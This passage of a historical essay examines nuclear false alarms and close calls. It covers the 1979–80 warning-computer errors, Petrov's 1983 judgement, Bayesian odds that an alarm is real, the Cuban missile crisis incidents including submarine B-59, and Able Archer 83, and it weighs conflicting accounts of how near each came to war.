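### Brzezinski's telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Gates's memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates wrote that the false alarm happened because someone had put exercise tapes into the computer.

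The tapes of a simulated attack caused the November 1979 alarm, but that alarm came at about 10:50 in the morning in Washington. The hour of the call fits 3 June 1980, and the numbers roughly fit that date too. Documents that the National Security Archive released in 2020 include Odom's comment on that night's conference call, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". After their release, Kimball (2019) revised *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* to date the call to 3 June, but kept the simulated attack as the cause, so his version still mixes the two events.

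Brzezinski or Gates probably merged two memories. The June date also makes the story harder to believe as told. If Odom learned of the alarm from the threat assessment conference, all three calls would have had to fit into about eight minutes, during which the officers on the line already thought the warning was false. The memo Brzezinski sent Carter the next day, *Missile Warning Incident*, was about the alarm and its unknown cause and did not mention a call. Brzezinski may well have had some terrible minutes that night, but the evidence for how close he came to waking the president is his own recollection.

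### What the senators counted

Hart and Goldwater give the number of conference calls over eighteen months:

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Most of the routine calls concerned natural events that resembled a launch, or missiles that threatened nobody. NORAD told the senators that computers or communications equipment also sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of these incidents before June 1980.

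Computers caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, the falling rocket caused another, and the fourth followed a real Soviet launch. On the night of 14 March 1980, Washington time, Soviet forces fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training, and the computed landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, records that SAC changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft began to roll. Officers ended the conference after five minutes, when they determined that the missiles had landed in Soviet territory.

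The senators concluded that the June alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. They also asked whether the same people could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. They found that four Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system, and that its computers were bought under the same rules as those for the payroll office. NORAD's planners conceived the system in 1968, but it did not come into use until 1979.

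### Petrov and the five missiles

The Soviet Union had a serious false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a few weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the false warning probably came from sunlight reflected off high clouds over a Montana missile base. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its sensors, but that night the sun, clouds and satellite lined up so that the light reached the sensors. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the following year.

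Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He made a good judgement under pressure, though the system's designers were proud of leaving such judgements to computers. It is much less certain that he prevented a war. Kimball writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but the system probably sent it up the chain of command automatically. Several command levels stood between him and any launch decision, and Soviet plans at the time called for leaders to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing.

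His rule would not always have worked. Soviet leaders feared a small, fast strike on their command centres, and five missiles could have been such a strike. On 9 November 1979, when a false warning showed 1,400 missiles, an officer who trusted the rule would have concluded that the attack was real.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that serious false alarms come three times a year, close to the rate of threat assessment conferences in 1979–80. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 percent a year, which is only a guess, and that the system would always detect one. An average year would then have 3 false alarms and 0.01 real ones, so the chance that an alarm is real would be 0.01 ÷ 3.01, or about 0.3 percent.

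An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If leaders think there is a 5 percent chance of attack this week, they should compare that with the 0.06 false alarms expected in a normal week. The chance that an alarm is real is then 0.05 ÷ 0.11, or about 45 percent. An alarm that an officer could safely doubt in a quiet year is now almost as likely to be real as false. If the crisis doubles the rate of false alarms, because more forces are moving and more people are watching them, the chance falls to about 30 percent.

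Independent sensors help more than anything on the warning screen. Suppose the other sensors would show no attack in 99 of 100 false alarms but in only 1 of 100 real attacks. If they show none, the chance of a real attack falls from 46 percent to under 1 percent. Duty officers made a similar check of the satellites and radars in 1979 and 1980. The check does not lower the chance of a real attack if all the sensors show one, or if an attack or a breakdown has cut the lines to them.

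Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore real ones. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined to prevent this.

### Launch on warning

If leaders wait out a false alarm, the result is some wasted fuel and a stressful night, but if they fire their missiles at once, they start a nuclear war. Even if a warning had a 46 percent chance of being real, a government that launched on warning would be more likely to start a war than to answer one. At the odds of a quiet year, it would start about 300 wars by mistake for every real attack it answered.

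The case for launching early is that a first strike may destroy missiles in their silos and kill the leaders who command them. In June 1980 Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, doubted that the American leadership would survive a Soviet attack on its communications. He proposed making command strong enough for the president to respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons had served a similar purpose since the 1950s. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. Like advance permission, Perimeter left the decision to launch to a few officers.

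Wright argued in 2015 that the United States gained almost nothing from being able to launch on warning. If a Russian attack destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles, about 1,050 warheads would remain on submarines. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings of Soviet Attack Nearly Led to War*, Huessy replies that the United States does not rely on launch on warning and would almost certainly wait. But American war plans have included the option since the late 1970s, so his assurance depends on each president deciding within a few minutes not to use it.

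### Did the human checks work?

Officials gave much the same answer after each alarm. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that the computer was only a "burglar alarm" and played no direct part in a decision to retaliate. The available record supports this. No American or Soviet officer is known to have launched a weapon because of a false warning, and in 1979 and 1980 duty officers recognized the errors within minutes.

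They had good conditions for doing so, because the direct sensors were working and showed nothing, and neither government expected war that week. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose study of these alarms the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation could have gone much worse. The Soviet launches of March 1980 came less than three months before the chip failed. Had they come on the same night, the officers would have seen false missiles on their screens while the sensors were detecting real ones.

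The people in the chain also followed procedures more than the official accounts suggest. On 6 June SAC sent its crews out again, although its officers had known for three days that the computers were producing false numbers. It kept the crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended. Starting engines is reversible, and SAC had good reason to protect its bombers. But Podvig points out that the officers had direct evidence that there was no attack and still gave great weight to a number on a display.

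In June, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission at once because critics would not trust an internal review. When the White House considered its own study of accidental nuclear war in July, Odom (1980) argued against it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*. He wrote that the Pentagon had already done a study and that a new one could open debates "we cannot win" about weaknesses in command and communications.

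## The Cuban missile crisis

In late October 1962 the American and Soviet governments both expected war, which neither did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The crisis combined weaknesses in authority, warning and communication that mostly appeared separately in other incidents. Several of them appeared on the same day, Saturday 27 October.

That spring Nikita Khrushchev had decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow in 1961 with a force of Cuban exiles. Missiles in Cuba would also offset some of the American lead in long-range weapons, and the United States already had missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov surveyed the island and assured Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles, according to The Cipher Brief. The historians Sergey Radchenko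 and Vladislav Zubok, quoted by the Wilson Center, call the plan "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble".

| Date (1962) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | A U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographs missile sites in Cuba |
| 16 October | Kennedy learns of the missiles and calls his advisers together |
| 22 October | Kennedy reveals the missiles on television and announces a naval blockade, which he calls a "quarantine" |
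| 24 October | The blockade takes effect, and SAC goes to DEFCON 2 |
| 26 October | Khrushchev offers to remove the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba |
| 27 October | Khrushchev adds a demand that American missiles leave Turkey; Soviet troops shoot down a U-2 over Cuba; another U-2 strays over Siberia; the submarine B-59 surfaces among American warships |
| 28 October | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles, after a secret American promise about Turkey |
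| 1 December | The last Soviet warheads leave Cuba |

During the crisis, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war on the American scale of military readiness. SAC had nearly 3,000 warheads aimed at the Soviet Union, according to the journalist Dobbs (2008). It kept dozens of armed B-52s in the air and moved other bombers to civilian airports. SAC's commander, General Power, on his own initiative, addressed his commanders over an uncoded channel, so Soviet listeners could hear how ready SAC was. The historian Serhii Plokhy argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dragon Lady Down* (2021) that the alert made Khrushchev fear an attack on the Soviet Union and softened his position. The alert also meant that more people were handling nuclear weapons and might make a mistake.

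### What Washington did not know

American intelligence never located a single Soviet warhead in Cuba. The National Security Archive (2013) has reconstructed from Soviet military papers what the ships had brought:

| Weapon | Warheads | Situation in late October |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 missile, range about 2,000 km | 36 | All 24 launchers could fire by 27 October |
| R-14 missile, range about 4,000 km | 24 | The warheads stayed aboard ship, and the missiles never arrived |
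| FKR cruise missile, range 180 km | 80 | American analysts mistook it for a non-nuclear coastal missile |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | An American aircraft photographed a launcher by 25 October |
| Bombs for Il-28 aircraft | 6 | Available for a few specially fitted bombers |

The warheads total 158. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* places them all in Cuba by the time of the blockade. But by the Archive's dates, the ship carrying the R-14 warheads arrived a day after the blockade began, and Soviet troops were still unloading tactical warheads from it on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October.

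The last three rows of the table list 98 tactical warheads, meant for use against an invading army or fleet. American planners assumed that the longer-range missiles had warheads but largely dismissed the possibility of tactical ones. The Pentagon estimated that an invasion would cause about 18,500 American casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons. McNamara learned about the tactical warheads from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana in 1992.

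Moscow kept fairly tight control of the R-12s, which officers in Cuba apparently could not fire without codes from home. The officers could physically fire the tactical weapons, and the rules for doing so kept changing. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky had told commanders before they left for Cuba that they could use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. A draft order of 8 September, much like Eisenhower's instructions to American commanders, would have given that permission if they could not reach Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. On 22 October he ordered General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to prepare to repel an invasion without using the nuclear warheads. On 27 October Moscow forbade any use of tactical nuclear weapons without its order.

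The Archive infers from this last order that officers in Cuba thought they already had permission to use nuclear weapons, and concludes that they would almost certainly have fired them at an American landing. The inference about permission is reasonable, but it is less clear that they would have fired. The most recent order prohibited it, and Pliyev might have obeyed, although his deputies broke a standing order on the same day.

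Dobbs found that by dawn on 27 October, Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles to a firing position 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. On the way, Soviet and Cuban soldiers had shot at each other over a jumbled password. The troops then waited for an order from Moscow that never came.

The US government also did not know about the Soviet nuclear weapons at sea. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes four submarines heading to Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. A fifth, B-75, carried two and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapon. The Soviet navy recalled it after Kennedy's speech. On 28 October a sixth set out for Pearl Harbor with orders to attack the base if war broke out.

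### The U-2 over Siberia

Early on 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska in a U-2 to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. He was supposed to fly to the North Pole and back. Compasses are of little use near the pole, so he steered by the stars, but the northern lights made them hard to see. By noon Washington time, when he should have been landing, he had crossed the Siberian coast more than a thousand miles off course.

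At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot down Maultsby's U-2. They could climb to about 60,000 feet, some 10,000 feet below him. SAC officers in Nebraska watched the chase on a screen by intercepting Soviet air-defence signals, but they could not tell Maultsby where he was without revealing that they could read those signals. A navigator in Alaska separately worked out that Maultsby was far to the west, because the navigator could see the sun rising and Maultsby, when asked, could not. Maultsby then picked up Russian music on his radio and turned for home.

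The Air Force sent two F-102 fighters to protect Maultsby. Under the alert, technicians had replaced their conventional missiles with nuclear ones. In theory a pilot needed the president's authority to fire one, but he was alone in the cockpit and had only to press a few buttons. Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, one of the pilots, wondered what he would do if he met Soviet fighters, since the nuclear missiles were his only means of defence. He never met any. Maultsby ran low on fuel, shut off his engine and glided back across the Bering Strait, where the F-102s found him.

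McNamara heard about the lost U-2 at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it entered Soviet airspace, and phoned Kennedy. Kennedy laughed bitterly and said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word." McNamara then learned that a second U-2 had already left on the same route and ordered it back. The next day Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the intruding plane for a nuclear bomber.

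The National Security Archive (2008) quotes an Air Force general's recollection that McNamara ran out of a meeting shouting that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow. The general must have embellished the story, because the hotline did not exist until 1963. The timings and the flight path are more reliable, since they come from Pentagon, White House and State Department records.

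Maultsby made an honest mistake. The more serious failures were that nobody in the Pentagon or the White House had thought to cancel routine flights near the Soviet Union, and that the standard alert procedure left the pilots sent to rescue him with only nuclear weapons.

### The U-2 over Cuba

That same morning Major Rudolf Anderson flew another U-2 over Cuba for more than an hour. Soviet commanders feared that he had photographed their missile positions, including the cruise missiles near Guantánamo. General Stepan Grechko, who was in charge of air defence, could not reach Moscow in time or find Pliyev, who had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night. With the plane about to leave, Grechko decided to shoot it down and told Pliyev's other deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it." Two missiles brought the plane down and killed Anderson.

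Accounts differ on how clearly this broke the rules. Plokhy writes that Moscow had explicitly ordered its troops not to fire on American aircraft. The National Security Archive (2008) quotes Garbuz's recollection that Pliyev had repeatedly asked Malinovsky for permission to shoot down spy planes and received no answer. Pliyev had certainly reserved the decision for himself. But his orders had changed overnight, from using every anti-aircraft weapon if the Americans struck to firing only if directly attacked. Malinovsky reprimanded Pliyev mildly, telling him that his men had been "too hasty".

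The Americans had some warning too. Shortly after midnight, a US Navy ship off Havana detected Soviet air-defence radars switching on. The Air Force cancelled three U-2 flights planned for that day but let Anderson's go ahead. An American aircraft near Cuba later picked up the radars that guide missiles to their targets. Its crew reported this to Washington but had no way to tell Anderson.

In Washington, Kennedy tried to understand why the Soviets would attack after Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of the previous evening. McNamara answered, "I do not know how to interpret it." They assumed that the Soviet government had ordered the attack, although two generals in a bunker had made the decision. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to bomb an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but Kennedy did not order the strike.

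### Alarms inside the United States

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the later false alarms, also documented several American incidents during the crisis. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm rang at other bases in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired it wrongly, and it gave the take-off signal instead. Pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts, so the crews of nuclear-armed interceptors started down the runway believing that war had begun. An officer drove out and stopped them by flashing his lights.

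A few hours later, the Air Force launched an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards the Pacific. The launch was a test scheduled before the crisis, and the missile carried no nuclear warhead. But by then SAC had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. If Soviet observers knew about those warheads, they could have mistaken the launch for an attack. No evidence has emerged that they noticed the launch, so it was more a failure to think ahead than a near disaster.

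Shortly before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at a radar in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida near Tampa. NORAD could only wait for the explosion, which did not come. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not working. The Air Force had hurriedly turned these radars towards Cuba that week, and their crews had little practice. When test data caused another false warning in 1979, officers could check it against working sensors.

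### Submarine B-59

The best-known event of 27 October took place near the blockade line and involved B-59, one of the four submarines on their way to Cuba. American ships and aircraft had been hunting it for days. It ran on diesel engines at the surface and on batteries under water, so it had to come up regularly to recharge. The Americans tried to keep it submerged until its batteries ran out.

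Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be travelling on B-59. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described compartments at 50°C and some at more than 60°C, with too little drinking water and several times the normal level of carbon dioxide. Men fainted at their posts. The submarines had unreliable contact with headquarters and learned about the crisis mostly from fragments of American public radio broadcasts.

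McNamara had authorized the Navy to signal submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, small explosives about the size of a hand grenade. When he explained this to Kennedy and his advisers on 24 October, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, noted that those minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President". The Navy sent Moscow, through the State Department, a description of the signal, which included "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". According to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said this notice never reached them, but Peace News writes that it did reach the submarine B-59. Either way, the men aboard would have struggled to tell a practice charge from a real one. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, compared the noise to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer.

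The rules for using the nuclear torpedo, which had about the power of the Hiroshima bomb, are unclear. The Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and made a hole in the hull. On another of the submarines, B-130, the officer guarding the torpedo told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* gives the usual story, that all three senior officers on Arkhipov's submarine had to consent. The National Interest's *Exposed* says two officers would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov's presence added a third. Neither Arkhipov's talk nor Orlov's published account mentions such a rule.

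The witnesses also disagree about what the captain, Valentin Savitsky, did. Orlov's version is in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, and the Archive has collected or summarized the others.

| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Below deck | While still submerged | Savitsky calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov |
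| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | Does not mention it | Savitsky saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |
| Ryurik Ketov | Commanding another submarine | After surfacing | A signals officer blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
| Anatoly Leonenko (torpedo officer) and Viktor Mikhailov (navigator) | Below deck | While submerged, and again after surfacing | By Leonenko's account, much the same as Ketov's |

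In Orlov's account, Savitsky shouted that it was time to blast the Americans, adding, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then gave up the idea and surfaced. The later accounts describe a second scare that night, while B-59 was on the surface. American aircraft flew over it at 20 or 30 metres, shone searchlights and fired cannon near it. Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an emergency dive and the torpedo. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw an American destroyer signalling with a lamp, apparently to apologize for the aircraft, and called Savitsky back.

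Even these versions conflict. Ketov said the order never reached the torpedo officer. Peace News, which follows Plokhy's book on the crisis, describes the crew closing the torpedo tube doors afterwards, which would mean they had begun to carry out the order. Arkhipov said the searchlight had blinded the captain, so he could not give any orders. He described an emergency dive only as a possibility, and said that after one nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been shooting at them. On the public record, Arkhipov is the best-placed witness, but the National Security Archive notes that he was defending the navy against an embarrassing newspaper story. In December 1962 the commanders drafted a report for Moscow that did not mention any incident on B-59.

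Savitsky probably called for the torpedo in anger or panic, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, but nobody has shown that a launch was minutes away. Burr and Blanton found that other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order at all. That now seems too dismissive, since two more men from B-59, Leonenko and Mikhailov, remember it. However, both told their stories after Orlov's had become famous, and neither was on the tower.

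Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, gave a similar order, partly to impress the Communist Party's representative on board. He had his men prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Orlov thought that an accident involving exhausted men and faulty equipment was a greater danger than a deliberate launch.

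In 2002 Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, gave reporters the "sound bite" that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The claim assumes that Savitsky would otherwise have fired, that the torpedo would have worked and that a general nuclear war would have followed. The last step is uncertain, but American carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges aboard, and Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev would have learned of the first explosion only after it happened.

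### Half a day for a letter

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to talk. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at about 9:45 a.m. Washington time. The staff translated it, encoded it and sent it to Washington in parts, the last of which arrived after 9 p.m. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle.

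By the time Kennedy's advisers met the next morning to discuss Khrushchev's letter, Khrushchev had broadcast a second one with harsher terms. The advisers wondered whether he had changed his mind or other Soviet leaders had overruled him. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his acceptance read on Moscow radio because it would arrive faster that way.

News also travelled slowly within each government. Malinovsky's report that Anderson's plane had been shot down reached Khrushchev more than 16 hours after the event. Plokhy argues that the news frightened Khrushchev into settling, because it showed he was losing control of his own troops. It was certainly one reason, but by then Khrushchev also had Kennedy's offer on Turkey and feared an American invasion at any moment.

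### How six days changed the American choice

Kennedy had almost a week between learning of the missiles and announcing what he would do. Secret recordings of the first meetings, on 16 October, show that most of his advisers favoured bombing the missile sites, and that Kennedy leaned the same way. Over the next few days, some advisers came to see a surprise attack on a small country as another Pearl Harbor. The Air Force also could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy chose a blockade because it would pressure Khrushchev and still leave an air strike possible later.

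Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that if President Kennedy and his advisers had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". The memoir flatters both brothers, and on the first day Robert had talked about finding a pretext to invade. But recordings of the meetings support this claim, because they show what the advisers thought before they changed their minds.

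Waiting gave the Soviets time to finish preparing their R-12 missiles, which were not all ready when Kennedy first heard about them. By 27 October all 24 launchers could fire. An early attack still looks dangerous in hindsight, since many tactical warheads were already on the island and an air strike would probably have led to an invasion.

The six days also depended on secrecy. Kennedy could take his time because Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, and newspapers that learned part of the story agreed to hold it. Secrecy had excluded people who might have improved earlier decisions about the bomb, but this time it also gave a small group of advisers time to argue and reconsider. It still excluded anyone who might have questioned what they believed about the warheads.

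### The warheads left in Cuba

In Khrushchev's words, the agreement of 28 October covered "the weapons you call offensive". It did not mention the tactical warheads, because Kennedy did not know about them. The Soviet government at first planned to leave them in Cuba. In early November, Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, proposed training Cuban troops to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons.

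Mikoyan changed his mind as he spent more time with Castro. Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an "unpublished law" prohibited the Soviet Union from giving nuclear weapons to other countries. He had probably made the law up. The warheads left by ship on 1 December, and American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying.

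### Control or luck

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, called Kennedy's handling of the crisis "brilliantly controlled". Dobbs describes exhausted leaders struggling with forces they had set loose. Burr and Blanton give some credit to each view, attributing the outcome to cool heads, professionalism and "some amount of luck".

Much of the record supports Schlesinger. Kennedy refused to retaliate for Anderson's death, although his advisers had agreed on a response in advance. Khrushchev turned his missile ships around to avoid the blockade, and on 27 October he forbade his troops to use tactical nuclear weapons. Both men were willing to make concessions to avoid war. Khrushchev retreated publicly, and Kennedy agreed to give up the missiles in Turkey. A stray plane or a false radar report was therefore less likely to lead to an attack than it would have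 been under leaders looking for a reason to fight.

But the two leaders could exercise restraint only over events they heard about in time. Kennedy learned of Maultsby's flight when it was nearly over, and Khrushchev learned of Anderson's death the next day. At Volk Field the outcome depended on one officer with a car, and over Siberia it depended on how high Soviet fighters could climb. If those fighters had shot down Maultsby, Kennedy would have lost two U-2s to Soviet forces in one day and had good reason to think Moscow had ordered both attacks.

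Luck mattered most in Kennedy's decision not to invade Cuba. When he rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice to attack, he did not know that Soviet troops there had 98 tactical nuclear warheads to use against a landing. He had other good reasons to refuse, including the danger that Khrushchev would respond by seizing West Berlin. If those reasons had seemed a little weaker, he would have approved an invasion, mistakenly believing that the defenders had no nuclear weapons to use against it.

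## How close the close calls were, and what they say about the odds

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy believed that the chance of war was "between one in three and even", according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. That figure covers any war with the Soviet Union, whether or not it became nuclear. Stigler (2016) quotes it in *The Danger of False Peril* and grants that it may have been too pessimistic. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had attended the same meetings and read the same reports as Kennedy, and he later put the risk of nuclear war in those weeks at no more than about one in 100.

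Scholars disagree just as widely about the other close calls. Some think the world escaped nuclear war largely by luck, while others think it was hardly ever in danger.

### Two tests for a close call

Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London research institute Chatham House. They looked for events in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. They left out weapons accidents, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought each side was hedging deliberately and had not misread the other.

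The 13 cases vary in kind. In October 1973, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. In August 1991 the leaders of a failed coup took the Soviet president's nuclear briefcase and kept it for about three days. In January 1995 Russia's warning system mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin received his briefcase and tracked the rocket for several minutes, until it was clear that the rocket would miss Russia. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying the rules.

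Benoît Pelopidas, who worked on that study, later offered what he calls the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020). Roughly, people were lucky if their controls do not explain why no weapon went off. Something outside the controls may have prevented the explosion, or a control may have failed in a way that happened to help, as when Soviet fighters could not climb high enough to shoot down Maultsby's U-2 in 1962. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas argues that overconfidence in control is itself dangerous.

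In *"On The Brink"—Really?*, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviewed 37 episodes (25 political crises and 12 technical incidents) to assess how near anyone in control of nuclear weapons came to using them. He concluded that none had come close to nuclear war, and credited prudent leaders and effective safeguards. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical, and writes that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably in 1962.

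Lewis and colleagues give weight to how easily events could have gone differently, while Tertrais looks at how far they actually went. The 1995 rocket counts as a close call for Lewis and colleagues because President Yeltsin had only minutes to judge a mistaken report. It was not close by Tertrais's test, since Yeltsin waited and nothing suggests he was about to order a launch.

Tertrais's approach can lead us to mistake a good outcome for good control. Kennedy's refusal to invade Cuba was prudent, but it also avoided a danger he did not know about, the tactical nuclear warheads on the island. The weakness of the Chatham House study is that Lewis and colleagues do not define "nearly". They write that they can say "with certainty" that the probability of nuclear use was higher than people had expected, but they give no figure for either the probability or the expectation.

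### Able Archer 83

NATO held an exercise called Able Archer every year to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the script for November 1983, Soviet troops invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO answered with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and when these failed to stop the invasion, it launched an all-out attack.

The timing was bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet commanders saw as an immediate threat to Moscow. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to appear in public.

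Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had sent its foreign stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November. The telegram wrongly reported that American bases had gone on alert and suggested that the countdown to a nuclear first strike might have begun. Some Soviet forces did increase their readiness, including air units in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the reports and advised against raising American readiness.

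American intelligence agencies decided in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Perroots disagreed, and said so in a letter when he retired in 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then investigated, and concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes the board's complaint that the president had received assessments that "understated the risks to the United States". But the board also admitted that it was hard to gauge how worried Soviet commanders had been.

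In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet sources to argue that no such scare took place. He traces most of the evidence to four published versions of Gordievsky's recollections, which later writers cited as if they were independent. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive. The board thought that a KGB project called RYaN had raised the alarm in Moscow. RYaN's staff wanted to detect preparations for a nuclear attack from signs such as full car parks at government offices, large blood drives and the evacuation of museums. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it were still to come, and the final list of 292 signs dates from 1986.

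Soviet leaders also did not behave as if they expected an attack. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. At the next, it decided not to shoot down any more foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when anyone who thought it was hiding a real attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert.

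This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders were not about to strike first. The Politburo's silence is informative because it did react to the airliner. Miles's evidence is weaker on what commanders in the field believed. In 2021, a year after his article, the US government released intelligence that the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe had ordered preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons" during the exercise. The order may have been a routine part of an alert. *Able Archer* (Fraise and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the evidence and concluded that nobody can yet say how close a call it was. Many of the KGB and Soviet military records that could help settle the question are still closed.

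Able Archer clearly fails Tertrais's test, since no leader is known to have considered launching a weapon. It probably fails the Chatham House test too, although Lewis and colleagues include it. They quote a senior Soviet staff officer, General Andrian Danilevich, as saying there was never a war scare at his headquarters. They also write that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, took part in the exercise, but Miles found no evidence for this, and Thatcher's diary for that week is full of ordinary meetings. There was still a smaller danger. If an aircraft had crashed or a radar had failed while Soviet bombers were on alert, a commander might have been quicker to believe the worst. Perroots's advice reduced that danger, whether or not he was right about what Soviet leaders feared.

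### Are accidents inevitable?

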